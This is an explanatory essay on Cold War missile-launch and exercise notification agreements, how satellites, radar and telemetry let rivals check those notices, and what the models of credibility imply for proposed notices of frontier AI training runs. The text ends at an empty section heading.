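# How satellites, radar and observers backed Cold War military notifications, and what fails to carry over to frontier AI

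## What did the notification agreements require, and what are national technical means?

Since 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have agreed to warn each other before certain military activities that could be mistaken for the start of an attack. From 1975 most European states made similar promises about large land exercises. The agreements also cover missile launches and dangerous activity at sea, and several still operate.

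On 3 March 2026 the US Air Force fired an unarmed Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), from Vandenberg in California. Its two test re-entry vehicles flew thousands of miles to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, according to KPAX's *Air Force conducts test launch of intercontinental ballistic missile* (2026). A heat sensor can detect such a launch but not whether the warhead is live, so a 1988 agreement obliges Washington to tell Moscow the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. Asked whether Washington had given notice of the test, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that the 1988 agreement "is working", as B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) recorded. The trade outlet C4 Defence (2026) reported his remarks as a plain confirmation that the notice had arrived. Four months earlier the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry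 Peskov, had confirmed notice of another Minuteman test and added that Russia does the same for its own launches, according to Fakti's *US Notifies Russia Before Today's Launch of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2025).

A notice (or notification) tells another state in advance about an activity that the state might see and misread. A notifiable event is an activity that an agreement obliges a party to announce. Notices are one kind of confidence-building measure, an agreed step that makes military activity more predictable without limiting forces. They remove one source of error before a crisis begins. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook of arms control terms, point out that the same forces can serve for attack or defence, and that crises force governments to decide in great uncertainty and with little time.

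A duty to announce launches does not limit weapons. The 1988 agreement does not restrict how many missiles a side may launch, how far they may fly or what they may carry, and it lets the state that sends the notice decide the size of the declared impact area. The duty to warn outlasted the caps on weapons. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired the month before the March 2026 test, but the two countries went on applying risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes.

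### The agreements, 1971 to 1990

Four of the eight agreements below deal with nuclear forces. These four and the 1972 naval agreement bind only Washington and Moscow. The other three, the Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna texts, cover land forces in Europe and are political commitments, not treaties. They require a state to announce an exercise when it exceeds a set size, called the threshold.

| Agreement | Event to announce | Lead time | Channel |
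|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 Accidents Measures | Missile launches that leave national territory in the other side's direction; nuclear accidents that risk war | "In advance", with no figure; accidents at once | Hot line for urgent messages, otherwise any channel |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea | Actions on the high seas that endanger ships or aircraft | 3 to 5 days as a rule | Public warnings to mariners and airmen |
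| 1975 Helsinki Final Act | Major military manoeuvres on land | 21 days | Diplomatic channels |
| 1986 Stockholm Document | Land exercises and troop movements above a lower threshold | 42 days | Diplomatic channels, in writing |
| 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | No new event: carries the missile launch notices of 1971 and 1972 | As in 1971 and 1972 | Satellite fax link between the two centres |
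| 1988 launch notification | Every launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | The centres |
| 1989 strategic exercises | One major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | 14 days | The centres |
| 1990 Vienna Document | Land activities of the Stockholm kind | 42 days | Diplomatic channels, with a dedicated network to follow |

The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first American-Soviet negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), early sessions showed that both sides worried about accidental war, and the delegations set up two working groups alongside the main talks, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the Washington-Moscow hot line. Both groups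 produced agreements, which the governments signed on 30 September 1971.

Most of the Accidents Measures text concerns things that have already gone wrong. Each side must tell the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also report when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if the event could lead to nuclear war. Only Article 4 covers future events, requiring advance notice of planned missile launches that "will extend beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party".

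Article 4 did not require notice of a test that stayed over the launching state's own territory, or of one that flew out to sea away from the other side. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 covered some of these launches, because a missile that comes down in international waters is a hazard to shipping. But its warnings only mark an area to avoid and need not name the hazard, according to the official account of the later launch agreement, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An analyst in Moscow or Washington therefore has to guess the reason for a warning. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of multiple ICBM launches, but not of single launches over home territory or any launches from submarines. FAS records that no agreement covered every strategic missile launch until 1988.

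### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

By then the two governments had built a better channel. Their agreement of 15 September 1987 created a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The two centres are linked, but each government staffs and controls its own. Friedersdorf (1988), the American representative to the Conference on Disarmament, passed on the full text in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament*. The first protocol assigns the centres to carry launch notices under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. Either side may also send other messages at its own discretion "as a display of good will".

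The second protocol deals almost entirely with communications equipment. It provides for two satellite circuits, one over the international INTELSAT system and one over the Soviet STATSIONAR system, with fax terminals of the same make and model at both ends. Moscow sends messages in Russian and Washington sends them in English. Devices at each end encrypt the traffic by mixing it with random data from floppy disks, and each side hands over keying material through its embassy. Technical experts and representatives of the centres meet to keep the link running.

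These arrangements make a notice quick, private and hard for an outsider to forge, but they don't test whether it is true. Beyond a yearly meeting about how the centres function, the protocols contain no right or procedure for querying a message against evidence. The link can also carry broader reassurances. On 11 September 2001, American officials used it to assure the Kremlin that the US defensive posture was not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Whether Moscow believed such a message had to depend on something other than the link itself.

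### Where national technical means got their legal standing

National technical means (NTM) are the remote sensors, such as satellites, radar and signals-interception equipment, that a state uses to check another state without that state's help. Both superpowers were already watching each other with these sensors before they named them in a treaty. Naming them changed the legal position of the watching.

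On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, usually known as SALT I, dealt with offensive missiles. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department summary, describes intensive research into ways to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Both agreements relied on national technical means (NTM) to do this.

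Article XII of the ABM Treaty has three provisions on verification, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) gives in full. Each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with international law. Each also promises "not to interfere with" the other's means when they are used this way, and "not to use deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it.

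The protection is limited. The concealment clause does not require a party to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a state that already built things under a roof could continue to do so. Article XII also ties both promises to checking compliance with the ABM Treaty, so it gives no general right to watch everything, and it does not mention launch notices. Article XIII sets up a Standing Consultative Commission for disputes, where each side could raise ambiguous situations and volunteer information.

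### NTM at work: the Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-known test of these clauses concerned a large phased-array radar, a type that steers its beam electronically and can track many missiles at great distance. Such radars are a legitimate part of early-warning systems, which use satellites and radars to detect missile launches and track the missiles, but they could also guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty forbade. Article VI therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar placed this way can give warning, but it is less well placed to direct interceptors than one deep inside the country.

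During the negotiations, American diplomats asked for the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them. They got neither, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, which is generally sceptical of arms control. The American negotiators were not too troubled because they expected to see any such radar early, since it takes five to seven years to build and is impossible to hide from a satellite.

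In July 1983 US intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing northeast, across Soviet territory. The receiver building was to be about 270 feet high and 500 feet long. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the satellites had missed the site for perhaps a year or more. Some observers blame inadequate surveillance. Koch and colleagues add that the analysts had no reason to give that region priority. A sensor capable of detecting a site may still take a long time to find it if nobody knows where to point it.

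When the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission later that year, the Soviet delegation answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge compliance until it was switched on. The agreed statements accompanying the treaty made an exception for large radars that track objects in outer space, according to the text at FAS, so the radar could be legal where it stood if the Soviet explanation was true.

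The photographs alone could not settle the radar's purpose, but they gave American analysts plenty of evidence. The radar's design, location and orientation were poorly suited to space tracking. In 1986 the CIA concluded that its main job was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet warning coverage. A group from Congress visited the site in 1987 and agreed that it was an early-warning radar, ill suited to space tracking and to directing a defence, but thought it was too far from finished to count as a violation yet. Defense Department officials were more suspicious and believed that Moscow had picked the site with missile defence in mind. No one still disputed what had been built, but views differed fairly widely on its purpose and how serious it was.

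Meanwhile, from 1985, Soviet leaders offered to stop work on the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States stopped modernizing its radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted that the radar be dismantled. Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, promising in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to take it down unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Supreme Soviet that the radar was a "clear violation" of the treaty.

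That was more than six years after the discovery. NTM had exposed the breach, but it ended because of American persistence and a change of leadership in Moscow. The prospect of exposure had not prevented it. Former Soviet officials have said that their government knew the site would break the treaty, and chose it because the legal alternative, at Norilsk, was on permafrost, where building would have been expensive and operation difficult. They expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality.

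### What this leaves open about the notices

At Krasnoyarsk, the United States had a limit to enforce and treaty-protected sensors, but no notice. The launch agreements provide for notice, but their text gives the parties no means of checking it. The 1988 agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988), has no article on verification and no reference to NTM. It provides for consultations if both sides want them.

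The satellites and radars were still there. A state can cheat on a duty to announce by carrying out a notifiable event without sending a notice, or by sending a notice that misdescribes the event. If the recipient's own sensors were likely to detect either kind of cheating, it could believe the notices without trusting the sender. Did rivals believe the notices because of these sensors, or for other reasons? The answer matters for any proposal, modeled on missile launch notices, that rival states notify one another of training runs for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

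## Why would a rival believe a notice?

A launch notice costs almost nothing to send, so a state preparing an attack could easily send a false one. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A credible signal is one that a liar would find too expensive or too risky to copy. GCSP's *Costly Signals*, a set of proposals on the war in Ukraine from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists steps such as ending attacks on ports and on civilian ships in the Black Sea. Each of these steps requires a government to give up a way of hurting its enemy, while announcing a missile test leaves all its options open.

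A notice is sometimes worth believing even when the rival can't verify it. Washington does not want Moscow to mistake a Minuteman test for an attack, so it has good reason to describe a real test accurately, and Moscow knows this. If both governments only ever wanted to avoid an accidental war, neither would need to check the other's notices. But in rare cases the sender has a different aim, such as launching a strike or testing a missile unseen, and its notice may look exactly like an honest one.

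Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, cites a definition of confidence building as the communication of "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". He adds that governments and analysts never agreed on a common definition. This one is still a useful standard. A message is hardly evidence until the receiver can compare it with something the sender does not control.

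### What a check can settle

An independent check can confirm that an event matched its description, detect an event that nobody announced, or show what an event was for.

Checking an activity against its notice is usually easiest, because the notice gives the time and place. Finding an activity that no notice mentioned requires constant watching over a wide area, and American satellites were slow to find even the huge Krasnoyarsk radar. Satellites and radar can often do both, but they are much worse at showing what an activity is for. They record heat, size or movement, while the purpose is found in plans and orders, which is why photographs of Krasnoyarsk did not end the dispute over the radar's purpose.

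Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes its purpose hard to judge from the equipment alone. This problem arose between the world wars, when the great powers discussed limits on air forces and British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). A photograph could show how many aircraft stood on a field, but little about how quickly a civilian aircraft industry could switch to making bombers.

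How much the missing answer matters depends on what the notice is supposed to achieve. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, a RAND study of the European measures (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986), reduced the publicly stated American and NATO objectives to three: discouraging the use of military threats for political intimidation, reducing miscalculation, and making surprise attack less likely. Confirming that an activity matches its notice helps against miscalculation, and catching activities that were never announced helps against surprise attack. Neither does much about intimidation, since a state that masses troops on a border to frighten its neighbour can announce the exercise accurately and may even want the publicity.

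### When hiding pays

Suppose a state gains an amount g if it carries out a notifiable event in secret and nobody finds out. If its rival detects the event, the state loses that gain and pays a cost c, which might be a diplomatic row, retaliation in kind or the end of the agreement. Call the probability of detection p. The expected value of hiding is then (1 − p)g − pc. If announcing the event is worth zero, hiding pays whenever

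p < g / (g + c).

With g = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so a rival that would catch one hidden event in four deters the omission, but one that would catch only one in six does not. Fairly poor sensors can therefore support a notice agreement, as long as the penalty for getting caught is large. If c drops to 1, the sensors must catch half of all hidden events, and at 0.25 they must catch four in five.

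Sceptics of arms control think c is often small. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a critic's broad charge and isn't specifically about notices, but the Krasnoyarsk case gives it some support. Soviet officials expected c to be small, and it was for six years.

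A state that detects cheating may also have a reason to keep quiet. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Carnegie and Carson on a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing proof that another state has cheated can damage the accuser's ability to detect cheating in future. A government that spots an unannounced launch with a secret sensor may therefore say nothing about it, to protect the sensor.

The gain from hiding a test is often modest too. The test itself is legal under the launch agreements, so a state that conceals one gains only secrecy, perhaps the chance to fly a new missile without foreign ships nearby to record it. For an actual attack, with g at 1,000 and c still at 4, detection would have to be more than 99.6% likely to make hiding a losing choice, and a government that had already chosen war would care little about the penalty for breaking a notification agreement. The rule explains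 why states might announce routine tests honestly, but protection against a planned first strike has to come from the receiver's warning systems and its ability to retaliate.

### How a notice helps the receiver read its own sensors

Sensors make a notice more believable, and the notice in turn helps officers interpret sensor readings. An officer who sees the heat of a launch on a screen has to judge whether it is a test or the start of an attack. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

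Suppose that, before the rival considers any message, a launch is 10,000 times as likely to be a test as an attack. Suppose also that a matching notice, meaning one that gives the launch's actual date, place and direction, precedes 98% of tests and 1% of attacks.

| | Matching notice | No matching notice |
|---|---|---|
| Of 10,000 tests | 9,800 | 200 |
| Of 1 attack | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Odds of attack to test | about 1:980,000 | about 1:200 |

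A matching notice makes an attack 98 times less likely relative to a test, and a missing notice makes one about 50 times more likely. Even without a notice, the launch is almost certainly a test, because tests with forgotten or garbled notices outnumber attacks 200 to 1. But those odds would justify waking people up and looking harder, whereas with a matching notice the odds of an attack are 1 to 980,000 and the officer could carry on with the shift.

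The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of attackers would send a matching notice. If half of them did, the reassuring figure of 1:980,000 would become 1:19,600. If attackers sent matching notices as often as testers, a notice would not help the officer distinguish a test from an attack. The share is low because a notice describes one launch from one area towards another, and a large attack would look quite different on the receiver's own sensors. Anyone can write a false notice, and a receiver without sensors could not tell whether it matched the launch.

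A missing notice is a weaker warning when the sender is careless about announcing its tests. If it announces only 80% of them, a matching notice is still nearly as reassuring as before, putting the odds of an attack at 1:800,000, but a missing notice now moves the odds only to about 1:2,000. Careless omissions teach the receiver to ignore missing notices, which are the part of the system most likely to warn of an attack.

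Launch warning also differs from ordinary arms control monitoring in the danger of false alarms. In their formal model, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss a violation but never falsely detects one. For an officer with minutes to judge a launch, mistaking a harmless one for an attack could be catastrophic, and a true notice makes that mistake less likely.

### What the sender gives away

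A notice can help a rival gather intelligence, because a government that knows a test's date, launch area and impact area can send ships and aircraft to record it. China's fear of helping American intelligence in this way illustrates one reason a state might prefer silence. Giving notice therefore carries some risk for the sender, so it is not quite cheap talk, at least when the receiver has the means to observe the test.

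Inviting scrutiny is riskier for a sender whose description is false, so the invitation makes an honest notice more credible. But an honest sender may have other secrets near the event, and the same scrutiny can expose them. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's introduction to a seminar by Vaynman, describes the general problem that information showing compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

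Coe and Vaynman's theory tries to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though doing so could save them money. Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating that seems to prevent agreement, but they argue that states refuse inspections because the visitors would learn too much.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In what they call a closed deal, the watcher relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepts. In an open deal the arming state helps, by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or volunteering reports. A closed deal works if

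δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat gains by becoming newly armed, compared with its position if caught and punished, and k is what the programme costs. S is the total value the deal saves both sides, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the watcher finds out, either by detecting the programme or by seeing the finished weapons. The simpler omission rule follows the same logic, with the deal's lost benefits as the penalty.

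Openness makes cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman show that if it had no other effect, some level of openness would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But openness may also improve the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. No agreement works if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than that limit allows.

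An inspection close enough to convince a rival can reveal more than the inspected state can safely show. The risk depends partly on the activity, because small, fast, scattered or civilian-looking work needs closer inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare producing fissile material, which needs a few large plants and is slow and hard to disguise, with turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. The risk also depends on what else is at the site. Iraq in the 1990s blocked inspections most often at presidential palaces and at the offices of the security service that both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him at the time. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

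A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing strategic missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

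That last case also shows a weakness in the theory. The inspection methods changed, but Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with bureaucratic incompetence than with military risk. How much openness a state will accept is partly a political judgement, so it is difficult to measure before a deal succeeds or fails. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. It argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty after leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

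By this reasoning, agreements on launch notices should be among the easier ones to reach. The notices reveal only a date and two areas, far less than an inspector would see inside a missile factory, and a rival's sensors have a good chance of detecting the launch anyway. A notice of a frontier AI training run may have to reveal more, and a rival may be less likely to detect the run on its own.

### The older argument over confidence-building

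Analysts debated what such measures could achieve long before anyone modelled the trade-off. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, calls them essential to better East-West relations during the Cold War, though secondary to formal arms control. Lachowski says the theory was that reassurance about military activity would improve the atmosphere for limits on weapons. He thinks the measures may have helped, but he gives the main credit for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe to the political upheavals in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

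Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian strategist who also served as defence and foreign minister, made one of the more careful cases for confidence-building measures. In a 1983 article that Lachowski cites, Holst wrote that the early measures aimed to "inhibit the political exploitation of military force", and later ones to reduce the danger of surprise attack. His later paper, *Confidence and Security Building in Europe* (1990), calls the first Helsinki measures mainly symbolic, valuable because they started a process based on shared interests in a divided continent. Holst also wanted lower thresholds for announcing exercises and surveillance on request, so he evidently did not expect symbolic measures to be enough.

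Thomas Schelling, the American economist and strategist, judged arms control by a stricter test, whether it made a disarming first strike harder. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts his complaint in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". He thought negotiators had haggled over the number of weapons and neglected their accuracy, readiness and speed. A launch notice changes none of these, so it leaves a deliberate first strike as feasible as before. It can still serve the same broad aim of stability by reducing the chance that a test starts a war by mistake.

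Cameron doubts that stability explains why the superpowers pursued arms control. He argues that they used it to manage shared problems, including the future of Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. If he is right, Washington and Moscow may have believed some of each other's messages mainly because both had reasons to keep their rivalry under control, and good sensors only made belief easier. The sensors and the shared interests existed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

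Critics of confidence-building measures mostly argue that they achieved less than expected. Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argues that supporters oversold the measures after the Cold War and underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreements. In her view, they take as much painstaking negotiation as other security arrangements and can fail just as easily. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little indication that the European measures made either side confident that the other's intentions were benign. Competitive bargaining left transparency incomplete, and participants increasingly used the measures to judge an opponent's military capabilities rather than its intentions.

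NATO, however, had not relied on the Warsaw Pact's good intentions. One objective it listed in 1983, quoted by Hughes, was to make it difficult for the Pact to mount an effective attack while complying with the measures. An attacker that announced its troop movements would lose surprise, and one that stayed silent would risk giving NATO early warning.

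## How could each side check a missile launch notice?

A receiver can check a launch notice only as closely as the notice describes the launch. The 1988 agreement requires few details and lets the sender keep some of them vague, which limits what a satellite or radar could confirm.

### The 1988 text, article by article

The main duty in the United States and Soviet Union's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), set out in Article I, is to give 24 hours' notice of a launch's date, launch area and impact area. It applies to "any launch" of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), whatever the direction or distance. The lead time is the easiest part to check, because the receiving centre logs when the notice arrived and a satellite records when the missile took off.

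Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned date, so a launch announced for Monday can take place as late as Thursday without a further message. The sender doesn't have to report a postponement within those four days, or a cancellation. Bad weather and technical faults often delay missile tests, so this rule spares both centres many messages. But if no launch occurs in the four days, the receiver can't tell whether engineers called off the test or nobody intended to carry it out. A state could send notices of tests it never planned for years without any breach for sensors to detect. It might even gain a little, since a rival that sent a ship to watch each announced test would waste the voyage.

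A launch without a valid notice is much easier to prove. The receiver needs only its own launch record and message log, and the sender can't explain the missing message as a change of plan. Sensors are therefore better at exposing missing notices than any other breach of the agreement.

A false description is harder to prove, because Article III lets the sender describe the launch loosely. For a submarine launch, the notice need only name a sea or bay, or a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of Russia. This vagueness protects the submarines, which are safe only while their location is unknown. For a launch from land, *Mitigating Miscalculation* describes the required launch area as precise (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), but the article requires only "the area from which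 the launch is planned".

The notice must also give coordinates for the impact area, as either a set of boundary points or the centre and radius of a circle. The sender decides how large the area is. A circle of 50 km radius covers about 7,900 square kilometres, and one of 500 km radius covers a hundred times as much. A receiver that tracks the warhead can show that it missed the smaller circle, but almost any plausible shot would land in the larger one. The sender has a reason to keep the area small, because it must also warn ships and aircraft to stay out.

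The remaining articles are mostly administrative. Article IV provides for consultations, Article V leaves obligations under other agreements unchanged, and Article VI keeps the agreement in force unless one side gives 12 months' notice to end it. The agreement has no verification article, so it gives neither side a right to data, a visit or an explanation.

The 1988 launch notification agreement has no verification provisions, perhaps because the two governments took it from the draft of a larger treaty that was to cover verification. In November 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed advance notice of all test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles, whatever their direction. According to Alberque and colleagues, Moscow then refused to consider such measures apart from a final treaty on strategic weapons. By 1988 both sides had put very similar launch-notice language into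 the draft of that treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In mid-May, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the Americans proposed taking the clause out and signing it at once. The Soviet side agreed on Sunday 29 May, and the foreign ministers signed it that Tuesday.

The 1988 agreement does not define an ICBM either, but this hardly mattered at the time. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, so any long-range missile that either side could legally test from land was an ICBM. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and the 1988 agreement does not require either side to announce launches of the missiles it had banned.

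### Following a test from launch to impact

In 1988, as now, the United States usually tested the Minuteman by firing it from Vandenberg to Kwajalein. Most Soviet test missiles launched from land came down on the Kura range in Kamchatka, in the Far East. Each side had sensors for every stage of such a flight, but geography made monitoring easier for one side than for the other.

| Stage of flight | American sensors in 1988 | Soviet sensors in 1988 |
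|---|---|---|
| Engine burn, about the first 3 to 5 minutes | Defense Support Program satellites (from 1970), high above the equator | Oko satellites (first launched in 1972, on duty from 1982), on long elliptical orbits |
| Coasting through space | Warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England (early 1960s) and at four sites in the continental United States (1980 to 1987); Cobra Dane, a radar on Shemya in the Aleutian Islands (1977) | "Hen House" warning radars around the Soviet border (from about 1970); newer radars at Pechora (1984) and in Azerbaijan (1985) |
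| Re-entry | Cobra Judy, a radar on a ship (early 1980s); Cobra Ball aircraft (from the 1970s) | Intelligence ships in international waters near American test ranges |

The heat of the engines is the first sign of a launch. Once the missile has climbed above the clouds, an infrared telescope on a satellite can detect its plume from 36,000 km. The American satellites rotated about six times a minute, so each telescope swept over the same spot about every ten seconds. A few sightings in a row gave the time of launch, its approximate place and a rough heading. That was enough to check the date and launch area in a notice, and to detect an unannounced launch.

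An infrared satellite can no longer track a missile once the engines stop, so its data give only a rough prediction of the landing point. On a 7,800 km flight, about the distance from Vandenberg to Kwajalein, a one per cent error in measuring the missile's speed at engine cutoff moves the predicted landing point by more than 150 km.

The American satellites covered the Soviet missile fields and test ranges, and most of the ocean areas from which submarines could fire. Soviet coverage was narrower. The Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side, so that a plume stood out against dark space, and did not reliably cover the oceans. The first Soviet satellite designed to detect a plume against the Earth below went up in 1991. So in 1988, Soviet satellites were more likely to miss an unannounced American submarine launch than American satellites were to miss a Soviet one. Moscow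 had to rely more on ships waiting near the ranges.

Radar picks up the flight after the engines stop, provided the missile is above the radar's horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, the greatest distance along the ground at which a radar can detect an object at height h is

d = R · arccos(R / (R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. At a height of 100 km the missile is visible only within about 1,100 km. At 1,200 km, close to the top of a flight from Vandenberg to Kwajalein, it is visible within about 3,600 km. The middle of that track lies more than 4,000 km from the nearest Soviet coast, so no ordinary land-based radar in the Soviet Union could follow the flight. The Americans were luckier. Shemya is less than 1,000 km from the Kura range, and Cobra Dane could track Soviet warheads through the later part of their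 flight.

A side can check the impact area much more closely with a good radar track than with an infrared sighting. The track also shows how many objects the missile released and gives some idea of their size and shape. But a dummy warhead built to the same shape and weight as a real one looks the same on radar.

Ships and aircraft watched the last few minutes of a missile's flight. Cameras on the Cobra Ball aircraft recorded warheads glowing as they entered the atmosphere. How fast an object slows down there depends on its mass and shape, so sensors near the impact area can reveal things about a warhead that a distant radar can't. Given the minimum 24 hours' notice, an aircraft based at Shemya could reach the area with hours to spare. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 890 km in that time, which is not far in the Pacific, so ships needed earlier intelligence or had to wait on station.

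By the end of a Soviet test, American officers could usually check every item in the notice against their own measurements. Soviet officers had less information, particularly about submarine launches. Neither side's sensors could directly show why a missile had been launched, but a single missile heading for the announced area of ocean or tundra was little cause for concern.

### Data from inside the missile

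During a flight test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to the engineers who built it. According to Alberque and colleagues, these include the missile's speed, acceleration and orientation, and the performance of each stage, the guidance system and the warhead-release mechanism. A rival's ships, aircraft and satellites can pick up the broadcast. The tester can hide the data by encrypting it or by encapsulation, which means recording it on board and recovering the recording afterwards.

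Outside measurements can't fully replace telemetry, the readings sent from inside a missile. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a missile's acceleration is its thrust divided by its mass. A 50-tonne missile with 1,000 kilonewtons of thrust and a 25-tonne missile with 500 kilonewtons therefore both accelerate at 20 metres per second squared. A radar measuring only their motion could not tell them apart, but telemetry on fuel use and engine performance could. Those readings help a rival work out how heavy a load the missile can carry, which mattered because START I limited that load.

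START I, signed in 1991, built its flight-test notice on the 1988 agreement and added details the other side would need to monitor the missile's telemetry. The treaty's *Protocol on Notifications*, available from the U.S. State Department, required each notice to state the telemetry frequencies to the nearest megahertz, the types of modulation, and whether the tester would use encryption or encapsulation under one of the treaty's exceptions. The requirement also applied to ICBMs and SLBMs used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. Alberque and colleagues write that the notice also had to name the type of missile, but neither the relevant paragraph of the protocol nor the summary published by FAS includes this requirement.

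The two sides also exchanged tapes of the telemetry. Under the protocol, a side that could not process a tape had 60 days from receiving it to report the problem, giving the missile type, the date of the test, the tape number and the minutes of poor data. It could also ask to buy playback equipment, and later ask for spare parts, repairs and training. A side demonstrating its tapes or equipment had to propose a date and place 30 days beforehand. NTM alone could not have replaced the tapes, because only the tester held a complete recording.

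Checking a launch notice did not require telemetry, because a satellite could detect an unannounced launch without data on the missile's fuel consumption. The parties exchanged telemetry to check compliance with the treaty's limits on missiles, which depended on things inside the casing, and they accepted revealing more about their missiles for that purpose.

START I expired on 5 December 2009, ending the broad duty to share telemetry from almost every flight test. New START later provided for a smaller exchange, covering up to five launches a year on each side, though Alberque and colleagues say that it did not carry over START I's telemetry provisions. The United States ended its part in the New START exchange in June 2023, in retaliation for what Washington called Russia's ongoing violations, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). Launch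 notices under the 1988 agreement continued.

### Bomber exercises

Notices of bomber exercises under the 1989 *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* are harder to check. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990, and either side can leave it on 12 months' written notice.

Satellites can photograph bombers gathering at airfields, and radio intercepts can pick up the exercise traffic. But the agreement requires notice of only one major bomber exercise a year, so holding a second without notice doesn't breach it, and the announced exercise can come as late as December. To prove a breach, a rival would have to track bomber activity for a whole year, then persuade others that some of it counted as a major exercise. The agreement is more useful as a courtesy about the exercise most likely to alarm the other side. Alberque and colleagues report that both sides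 have used it regularly.

### The record since New START's suspension

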